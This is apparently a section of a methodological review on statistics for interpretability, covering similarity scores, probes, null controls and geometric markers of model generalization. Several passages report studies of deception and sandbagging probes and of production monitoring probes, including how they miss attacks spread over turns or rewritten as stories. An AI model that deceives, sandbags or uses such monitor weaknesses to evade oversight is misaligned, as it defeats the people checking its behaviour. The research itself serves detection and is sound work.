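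A noise ceiling based on differences between individuals may count real computation as noise. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes such ceilings as common practice. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) model each person's response as noise plus a mixture of shared signals whose weights can differ between people. They found that the usual estimators underestimate the ceiling in various settings.

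Suppose ten people respond without any noise, five with one signal and five with a second, uncorrelated signal. Correlating each person's responses with the average of the other nine gives a ceiling of 0.62. A model that contained both signals, with weights fitted to each person, would score 1.

RSA has a weakness similar to the one Maier and colleagues found in models that predict activity at each recording site. The two XOR networks described earlier had no noise and gave identical answers, yet their distances had a correlation of −1. A lower bound computed from those two networks would also be −1.

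An analyst can measure the noise in a network's activations by running the same model twice on the same inputs. If the activations match, the differences between training runs are real, and it is better to report how similar the training runs are than to divide the similarity score between models A and B by a "ceiling". If the training runs refuse the same requests but have very different geometries at a layer, similarity at that layer is a poor guide to refusals.

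### A separate score for each prompt

*Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis*, a reviewed preprint in eLife, handles variation across inputs by giving each input its own score, the correlation between matching rows of two RDMs. It then analyzes these scores with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each person and each stimulus its own offset. This method was more sensitive than ordinary RSA in simulations and in one set of brain scans.

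For A and B, the analyst could score each prompt by how similarly the two models represent it relative to the other 511, then test whether low scores are more common on prompts that one model refuses and the other doesn't. They may not be. In the four-prompt example, every row of P's RDM has a correlation of 0.88 with the matching row of Q's, although the networks behave differently on two of the prompts.

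The method doesn't solve the problem of dependence either. The distance between prompts 3 and 7 appears in both of their rows, but the regression assumes that the rows are independent. A reviewer who raised this saw no increase in false positives in the simulations but found no clear justification for the assumption. The reviewer also objected that the method treats the model's RDM as the true one and every mismatch as noise. This might be defensible when an experiment shows each stimulus only once and can't measure the noise directly, but it makes little sense for two networks, because a mismatch between them is a real difference. The row scores are still a convenient way to find prompts worth examining.

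### When the claim is about many models

Some studies report that geometry correlates with behavior across models. The unit of observation is then the model, however many prompts each one processed. Suppose an analyst measures CKA with Model A and agreement with A's refusals for 12 other models, and finds a correlation of $r = 0.6$. The usual 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.6) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{12-3}}\right)$$

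The interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. Testing the same 12 models on ten times as many prompts would measure each model more precisely but would not add any models.

Comparing every model with every other does little to reduce the uncertainty. Twelve models make 66 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in 11 of them, just as each prompt appears in many entries of an RDM. Treating them as independent would wrongly shrink the interval to 0.42–0.74. The analyst has to resample models and recompute all their pairs instead. The same applies to the 204 pairs in Gröger and colleagues' study.

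Twelve models may provide fewer than 12 independent observations, because models from one family often share training data, architecture and fine-tuning methods. If the 12 models came from four families and the members of each were practically identical, there would be only four observations, and the interval would run from −0.85 to 0.99. The effective number of observations usually lies between the number of families and the number of models.

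Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) rejects treating them as independent observations, and *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) tests predictions by leaving out whole lineages at a time. *Computational Typology* (2025) separates correlations across language families from those within them. In one analysis, two grammatical features were clearly correlated across families, but the within-family estimate was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

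CKA may predict refusals across model families but not within them. For example, companies with better training data might produce models that have higher CKA with A and are more likely to refuse what A refuses, even if CKA doesn't predict refusals among one company's models. The relationship within a family is the relevant one if Model B is a new size in a family the analyst has already studied, but the relationship across families matters more if B comes from a new developer.

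To resample by family, the analyst draws families with replacement and includes every model from each family drawn. Four families allow only 35 different combinations, so the resulting interval is rough. Leaving out each family in turn is also useful. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.1 without one family, most of the evidence comes from the difference between that family and the rest.

Permutation tests can also account for model families. With three models in each of four families, shuffling the refusal results only within families tests the relationship within them and allows 1,296 arrangements. Shuffling each family's results as a block tests the relationship across families but allows only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04.

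### Which data would narrow the interval for Models A and B

Schütt and colleagues advise collecting more of whatever currently limits generalization. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the average CKA between A and models trained like B from 512 prompts and five training runs of B. If the choice of prompts contributes 0.01 to the standard error and the choice of runs contributes 0.04, the total is about 0.041. Doubling the prompts leaves it at about 0.041, while doubling the runs reduces it to 0.030.

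If the claim concerns only models A and B, the analyst doesn't need more training runs. The analyst should collect more distinct requests, since rephrasing existing ones adds little information, and record both models' replies as well as their activations.

To forecast refusals from CKA, the analyst needs more models, preferably one or two from each of many families. With 50 unrelated models, the interval for a correlation of 0.6 would narrow to 0.39–0.75. But even if the correlation were known to be exactly 0.6, a linear forecast would leave 80% of the original spread in agreement. If kappa has a standard deviation of 0.2 across models, the 95% range for B's kappa would still extend about 0.31 on either side of the forecast. To narrow that range, the analyst needs a better predictor or B's replies to a sample of the requests.

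## Using probes to predict behavior

A probe trained on B's own activations might predict B's behavior better than a similarity score does. Unlike the score, a probe gives a separate prediction for each prompt. People take a successful probe as support for three different claims.

- The layer contains the information. Accuracy on held-out prompts, compared with a suitable baseline, can establish this.
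- The network uses the information. This needs evidence that changing the information changes the output.
- The activation forecasts what the network will do. This needs labels that record the network's behavior, and activations from before the behavior happened.

A layer can contain information that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe can decode harm perfectly in network Q, whose readout refuses English prompts whether or not they are harmful. Unused information can still predict behavior. If most harmful prompts in a dataset are long, a probe for length will predict most refusals by a model that refuses harmful prompts regardless of length, but it will fail on short harmful prompts. An early activation that the model does use may predict little, because later reasoning or random sampling also affects the outcome.

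### Reverse inference and the decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists debated these distinctions first. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a brain region. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that learning, surprise and attention also activate it, so an active amygdala does not show that someone is afraid. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference".

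Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that reverse inference is not deductively valid but can provide evidence, and that the strength of the evidence depends on how selective the region is. Suppose half of all tasks involve fear, and a region is active in 80% of those and 40% of the others. When the region is active, the probability that the task involves fear is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If the region were active in only 5% of the other tasks, the probability would be 94%.

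Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argued in *Decoding the Brain* that decoding information from a pattern of brain activity is not strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They called the opposite assumption the "decoder's dictum". Decoding had seemed to allow stronger conclusions because a classifier can use the whole pattern of activity in a region, but they argued that a linear classifier will exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In brain scans, for example, classifiers decode visual motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area V5/MT+, which specializes in motion (86% versus 65% accuracy in one study). Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Scans of one part of the macaque brain did not reveal which face the animal was looking at, although recordings from single neurons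 there did.

One could also require that the decoded information predict behavior. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged shapes in a scanner. A classifier could decode the shape's category from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex only when they answered correctly. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept such results as evidence that the brain uses the decoded information, but not as proof, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with whatever the brain uses.

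That correlation may be enough for someone who only wants a forecast. The objection then becomes the practical question of whether the correlation will hold in new cases.

### Control tasks and information the network doesn't need

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. The network can't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

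| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its accuracy largely by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify.

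Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but criticized this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. A probe therefore does best on the control task purely by memorizing each word's label, which makes the control unlike the task it is supposed to match.

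Later researchers have designed controls for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Model B, the analyst could shuffle the refusal labels within each topic to see how much of a probe's success comes from topic.

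Even a selective probe can find information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance (50%).

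### Probes that work on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and averaged each layer's activations within each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether a review was positive, with significance at the 5% level before any correction. A simple probe also classified the reviews better than chance.

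Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe succeeds on a random network because the network still gives different words different vectors, so the average vector for a sentence reflects which words it contains. The probe can then learn that sentences containing "dreadful" tend to be negative.

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail.

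- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on uncorrected multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well. With the 512 prompts in which harm and topic coincided, a "harm probe" and a "topic probe" would be the same probe.
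- Mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when someone reports that a probe can decode sentiment as evidence that the network computes it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. More data reduces estimation error but doesn't resolve non-identifiability. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to test inputs or interventions for which they make different predictions.

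The proposed remedy is to compare the real network with randomized copies.

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its held-out accuracy.
2. Randomize the network's weights, run the same inputs and train a new probe in the same way.
3. Repeat with, say, 100 randomized networks.
4. Compute the p-value as for calibrated CKA, with randomized networks in place of shuffles.

Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The researchers used 100 in each of three experiments.

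| What the probe predicts | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the randomized networks |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomized networks |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers were significantly better than randomized layers on top of trained word vectors |

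At the 5% level, the sentiment result means that at least five of the 100 randomized networks performed at least as well as BERT at each layer. BERT's layers still contain information about sentiment, much of which is available from the words themselves. Training had not made that information clearly easier for this probe to extract, although the gap between BERT and the randomized networks widened in later layers. In the experiment on places, the trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through randomized layers reduced this to about 38%.

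Each type of null, or deliberately broken comparison, answers a different question.

| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe do this well if the labels had nothing to do with the activations? |
| Control task | How much can this probe memorize? |
| All weights random | Did training make the property easier to decode than it is from the inputs and the architecture alone? |
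| Trained word vectors, later layers random | Do the later layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Partly trained network | How much had the network learned by that stage of training? |
| Randomly rotated layer | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |

The wrong null can make a test meaningless. For example, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. None of these nulls can establish that the network uses the probed property.

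A probe can predict behavior accurately even if it fails the comparison with randomized networks. But if activations from a randomized copy of B predict B's refusals as well as B's own activations do, the analyst could probably have made the same predictions from the wording of the prompts.

### How to build a probe that forecasts

To predict what B will do, the analyst has to train the probe on prompts labeled by what B did, such as whether it refused. A probe trained to recognize harmful prompts will wrongly predict refusals for the harmful requests that B answers, and these are often the important ones. If B samples its replies at random, it is better to run each prompt several times and predict how often B refuses.

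Some behaviors are much harder to label. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open-weight models by asking each model a question neutrally to get its normal answer, then asking again under pressure and looking for contradictions. When another language model checked these candidate lies against the full record, about 25% of the labels changed. A probe trained on the original labels would partly have learned to predict random changes of answer.

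The activations have to come from before the behavior, for example from the last token of the prompt. If they include the reply, the probe may simply detect an apology at the start of a refusal. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes depend on such clues when detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behavior, such as instructions or reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. For models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, probes scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

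Early predictions can be weak, especially if the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the first word of the answer to predict whether a model would succeed. On one task, with GPT-OSS-20B on its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small nonlinear probe had 0.76, so the linear probe missed some information that was already present in the activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 when predicting, just before the model began to reason, whether a particular marker would appear later. Directions derived by contrasting two sets of examples had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, about chance.

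The training and test data should come from different scenarios. Even if paraphrases stay on the same side of the split, all the requests may share a format, a source or a story. Holding out whole scenarios, such as every conversation about medicine, gives a better estimate of how well the probe will work in a new one. The analyst should choose the layer using only the training data, for the same reasons as with CKA.

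Finally, the probe needs to beat a classifier trained only on the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with the best of several classifiers, which use single words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters, or prompt length alone. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts events in stories, cuts off the text at the character where it records the activation. Its probes have to do significantly better than two classifiers based on a modern text-embedding model.

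Comparing the probe with these text classifiers shows whether B's activations make prediction easier in practice. If the probe does better, that does not prove that the text lacks the information, because B computes its activations from the text. A sufficiently powerful text classifier, such as one that contained a copy of B, could always match the probe.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the models reasoned, probes predicted the decision only slightly better than a text classifier. They did substantially better after the reasoning, which suggests that much of the decision formed during it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that linear probes on ordinary text could predict the next few tokens, but at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

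### How well probes transfer to new settings

Probes for deception often work well in the setting that produced their training data and poorly elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in three other settings. AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 in two insider-trading settings and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the new settings themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the probed layer contained the necessary information, but training on the role-playing data had produced a probe that relied on the wrong directions.

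Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to a few of the layer's 100 leading principal components and still fitted its weights only on role-playing data.

| Components available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model judged likely to generalize | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 14 chosen using labeled examples from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

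The language model chose components by reading the role-playing examples that most and least activated each one. Its selection closed 78% of the gap to the last row for the insider trading report but only 25% for sandbagging. In both settings, choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than choosing them with labeled examples, so here too the largest directions were not the most informative. The last row is an upper limit because it uses labels from the setting being tested, which someone facing a new setting would not have. The study covers one model and one source of training data.

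Detectors may transfer poorly because researchers often train them on off-policy examples, meaning text the model did not produce. A detector might learn features of that text instead of the model's own deception. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by collecting about 200,000 examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings where the models lied spontaneously or under pressure. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On types of lie included in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

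On-policy data was therefore not enough to solve the problem. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, so simple probes might behave differently. Training on claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did.

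AUROC can make weak detectors look more useful than they are, because it averages over all thresholds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested five deception probes on unfamiliar data and found AUROCs from 0.571 to 0.722. At a threshold allowing false alarms on 1% of honest cases, the probes caught only 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive ones.

Probes can also fail to transfer from short prompts to long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, where hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code might surround the request.

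| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to the highest-scoring tokens after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighboring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
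| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over every token can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. If the request has 100 tokens that each score +20, and 900,000 tokens of code each score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score fixes this, but a long harmless prompt is then more likely to be flagged because of a single token. Averaging over short windows is a compromise, and it avoided training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

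The window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect the same attacks, missed 14% and 21%. The probes detect harmful requests, so their accuracy does not measure how often Gemini would comply.

Probes can detect a behavior or type of request in data that resembles their training data, often with an AUROC above 0.9. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well overall as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Probes can also help identify which cases need a closer look. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

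For Model B, this supports using a probe on more prompts from the same sources as the probe's training data, but gives little support for using it on requests disguised as fiction. The analyst also can't apply a probe trained on A directly to B, even if their layers have a CKA of 0.93, because the neurons of separately trained models do not correspond. The analyst would need to fit a map between the layers and then test the probe again against B's replies.

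### Why most alarms for rare behavior are false

Suppose a probe detects 95% of cases of some behavior and raises false alarms on 1% of the other cases. If the behavior occurs once in 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases will include 100 real ones, of which the probe catches 95. It will also raise 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 0.087,$$

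or about 9%. If half of all cases involved the behavior, as in many test sets, 99% of alarms would be correct. The probe is the same in both situations, so a balanced test set can't tell us how much to trust an alarm in use.

An alarm that is right about 9% of the time can still be valuable, because it raises the probability of the behavior from 0.1% to about 9%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.005%. Whether this is good enough depends on what is done after an alarm. Sending 1,094 cases out of 100,000 to a more careful check is often reasonable, but automatically blocking 999 harmless users to stop 95 harmful ones may not be. If the second check caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about 90% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a strange prompt might cause both to fail.

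Few probes detect 95% of real cases while flagging only 1% of harmless ones. If the scores for both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, this requires an AUROC of about 0.998. Even an AUROC of 0.95 would give only 50% detection at the same false-alarm rate. The best deception probe on unfamiliar data in *Probing and Steering* detected 7.5%. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 cases, fewer than 1% of that probe's alarms would be correct.

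Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about 90% of alarms correct if the probe still detected 95% of real cases, but a stricter threshold usually misses more real cases. Verifying such a low rate also takes a lot of data. If 256 harmless prompts produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the analyst would need about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

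## Testing a geometric forecast on new models and data

A probe that works on one model may fail on another, and so may a geometric measure that seems to explain why some models behave better than others. If researchers chose a measure because it correlated with behavior in some models, they still need to test whether it predicts the behavior of others, just as they need to report results on data they didn't use to choose it.

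### What to decide before the test

Before looking at the new models, the analyst should fix the marker (the number computed from the activations), the layer, the inputs, and the threshold or formula that turns the marker into a prediction.

The analyst also needs to fix the forecast's direction before the test, because it is easy to explain a result either way. Tightly packed classes could mean that a network has learned its task well or that it has specialized too much. A marker with no predictive value has a 25% chance of identifying the better model in at least six of nine new pairs. If the analyst can choose the direction after seeing the results, this rises to 51%.

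A geometric forecast also has to be more accurate than forecasts that are easier to make, such as those based on in-distribution accuracy, model size, release date or the average result for earlier models. The best alternative is often to measure the behavior itself on a small sample. Suppose Models A and B each refuse about half of some new kind of request, and the analyst tests both on 50 such requests. If they agree on 45, kappa is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.085. In the earlier example, where the similarity score had a correlation of 0.6 with kappa, the typical error was about 0.16, nearly twice as large.

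### Markers modeled on medical tests

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from medicine, where doctors used blood pressure and cholesterol to anticipate disease before they understood the mechanisms. Chou and colleagues looked for numerical markers, computed only from familiar data, that could be used to predict failure on unfamiliar data. They searched for these markers in small networks they had trained, then tested the best ones on published networks.

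Their markers describe the cloud of points that each class of images forms in the layer before the output. The underlying theory concerns how easily a linear classifier can separate these clouds. Project them onto a random subspace and find the smallest number of dimensions at which they remain separable at least half the time. This number, the critical dimension, is

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})},$$

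where $P$ is the number of classes. The other three quantities give most weight to the points that constrain the classifier most, much like the support vectors of a support vector machine.

- Effective dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, estimates how many directions each cloud varies in.
- Effective radius, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its center from the origin.
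- Effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, runs from 0 to 1. It falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate, and approaches 0 if each class collapses to a point.

One published version of the image classifier MobileNet has an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, and another has 10.06 and 0.924. If both had a radius of 1, separating two classes would take about 13.7 dimensions in the first version and 10.9 in the second. The version with the lower dimension separates its training classes more easily, but Chou and colleagues found that such networks tend to do worse on new classes.

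### The search for a marker

The experiment used ResNets, VGGs and other convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each architecture was trained with two optimizers, with 48 networks per pairing, one for every combination of four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on test images.

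To measure performance on unseen classes, the researchers froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer, using either the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or a subset of ImageNet. The forecast is therefore about how well a new classifier could perform using that layer.

Networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely in performance on the new classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active neurons, correlated weakly and inconsistently with that performance. Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio correlated strongly and positively with it across architectures, optimizers and both sets of new classes. These measures worked about as well when computed on training images as on test images.

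Chou and colleagues suggest that heavily compressed networks rely on too few features. A network that represents every dog almost identically can still recognize dogs, but a new classifier trained on its representations will separate breeds poorly. The relationship holds only among trained networks of similar accuracy. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds and generalize badly, so an analyst can't just choose the network with the highest dimension.

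### The test on published networks

They then applied the markers to 20 architectures from PyTorch's public collection, each available with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher accuracy on ImageNet, the original task. They predicted that the version with both higher dimension and higher utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if either difference was within the estimation error. They measured transfer by the accuracy of new linear classifiers on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

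Chou and colleagues report that 92 of 126 predictions were correct (73%), compared with 37.22% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy. This tests the forecast on new models, since PyTorch's networks were not in the original sweep and came from very different training procedures.

The published text describes verdicts for 15 architectures, but the table lists 14, and 14 architectures times nine datasets gives the 126 predictions. The 37.22% figure can't refer to those 126, because no whole number of correct predictions out of 126 gives that percentage. It equals 67 of 180, so it appears to cover all 20 architectures on the nine datasets.

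### Would always choosing v1 work as well?

Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right so rarely that the opposite rule would have forecast well. Because v2 always has the higher accuracy, the opposite rule is to always choose v1, which requires no geometry. The marker also chose v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures. The following counts are calculated from the published table; Chou and colleagues do not report them.

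| Rule | 11 convolutional networks | 3 vision transformers | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric marker | 80 of 99 | 12 of 27 | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Always v1 | 73 of 99 | 12 of 27 | 85 of 126 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 26 of 99 | 14 of 27 | 40 of 126 (32%) |

One comparison was a tie and counts as wrong for every rule. The marker's whole advantage over "always v1" comes from WideResNet, where it chose v2 and was right on eight of nine datasets. On the vision transformers it did slightly worse than chance. For these models, the "v1" weights come from training only a linear classifier for ImageNet and the "v2" weights from fine-tuning the whole network, so "v1" does not mean older weights.

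The six architectures missing from the table, for which the marker favored neither version, provide some evidence that it is informative. If the 37.22% does cover all 20 architectures, v2 won 27 of the 54 comparisons for these six. So v1 won 72% of comparisons where the marker favored v1, at most 50% where it favored neither, and 11% for the one architecture where it favored v2. We would expect this order from an informative marker, but it depends on very few architectures.

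The 126 predictions are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, which account for 58 of the 92 correct predictions. If PyTorch changed its training recipe in a similar way for all eight, they are little more than one test of that change. Counting correct predictions also treats a difference of 0.2 percentage points the same as one of 17.

The choice of marker matters less than the headline result suggests. Chou and colleagues tried several other markers and pairs of markers. Their predictions were correct 62% to 76% of the time. The accuracy of "Always v1" is also in this range, although each marker yields predictions for a somewhat different set of architectures.

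Separating the marker from the simple rule would require more pairs like WideResNet, in which the marker favors the version with higher ImageNet accuracy. With 20 such pairs from different families, the marker would have to identify the better version in at least 15 to reach a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Another good test would use several training recipes for each architecture, matched on ImageNet accuracy, so that neither accuracy nor the version label could predict the result. The CIFAR-10 sweep comes close to this design, but it isn't an independent test because the researchers found the marker there.

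A correct forecast may matter only if the user keeps the network's weights frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, both versions reached similar final accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### New classes and corrupted images need different forecasts

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images of the same ten classes. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor here, but it was not reliable, and the geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption.

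A one-neuron example shows why compression could help with corrupted images but hurt with new classes. Suppose a network places cats at 0 and dogs at about 4, with the boundary at 2, and noise moves each image by a random amount with standard deviation 1.

| Positions of the two breeds | Noisy dogs recognized as dogs | Breed identified by a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniels at 3, terriers at 5 | 92% | 84% |
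| Spaniels at 3.9, terriers at 4.1 | 98% | 54% |

Compressing the dogs moves the spaniels away from the boundary with cats but nearly erases the difference between breeds.

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report two geometric predictors of accuracy on shifted images from the same classes. They saved checkpoints while training a network on CIFAR-10 and, within each class, linked images that were among each other's nearest neighbors. They computed both predictors from the resulting graphs. Torsion summarizes the complexity of the whole graph and rises when there are many alternative routes between points. Curvature is high when linked images have similar neighborhoods. Checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature tended to be more accurate on the shifted images.

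Simpler measures did even better. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with accuracy across checkpoints.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly activations spread over directions) | 0.93 |
| Average length of the activation vectors | −0.91 |
| Torsion | −0.88 |
| Curvature | 0.68 |
| CKA | 0.11 |

The comparison omits in-distribution accuracy, the strongest predictor in Chou and colleagues' tests on corrupted images. It also omits the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy generally improves during training, so anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. The reported p-values are consistent with about 20 checkpoints for curvature but about 45 for torsion, so the rows may not be comparable.

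The researchers also used the markers to choose a checkpoint without labels from the shifted data. Selecting by torsion gave epoch 199, which had the best accuracy (89.75%), but this was the latest checkpoint listed, so stopping at the end of training would have worked equally well. Selecting by curvature gave epoch 60, with an accuracy of 71.25%. The result on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a harder set of corrupted images, is more interesting because the best checkpoint came early, at epoch 40. Selecting by torsion gave epoch 20 and by curvature epoch 60, both within 0.6 percentage points of the best accuracy (33.01%). Judging these selections would require knowing how the final checkpoint or a random one performed.

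Hazratian and Zia controlled for some other explanations by shuffling the labels or rewiring the graphs, which made the correlations collapse or reverse. This shows that the markers depend on how images of the same class are arranged, but that arrangement could still merely track training time.

The two studies seem to disagree, since one associates better performance with less compression and the other with simpler, smoother classes. But they measured different kinds of geometry and forecast different outcomes. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such outcomes can diverge in the same networks. They varied how strongly networks adapted their internal features to CIFAR-10. As adaptation increased, accuracy on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images improved, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved at first, then dropped sharply in the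 most strongly adapted networks.

This supports the idea that features can become too specialized, but it isn't a forecast, because the geometry that explained the drop came from the new classes. Their clouds had become wider in one architecture and higher-dimensional in another. Someone who already has labeled images from those classes can measure accuracy on them directly.

The results are therefore compatible, but a marker needs a separate test for each kind of shift. Having B answer misspelled versions of familiar harmful requests is more like corrupting images, while having it distinguish categories of harm that it never learned to separate is more like introducing new classes.

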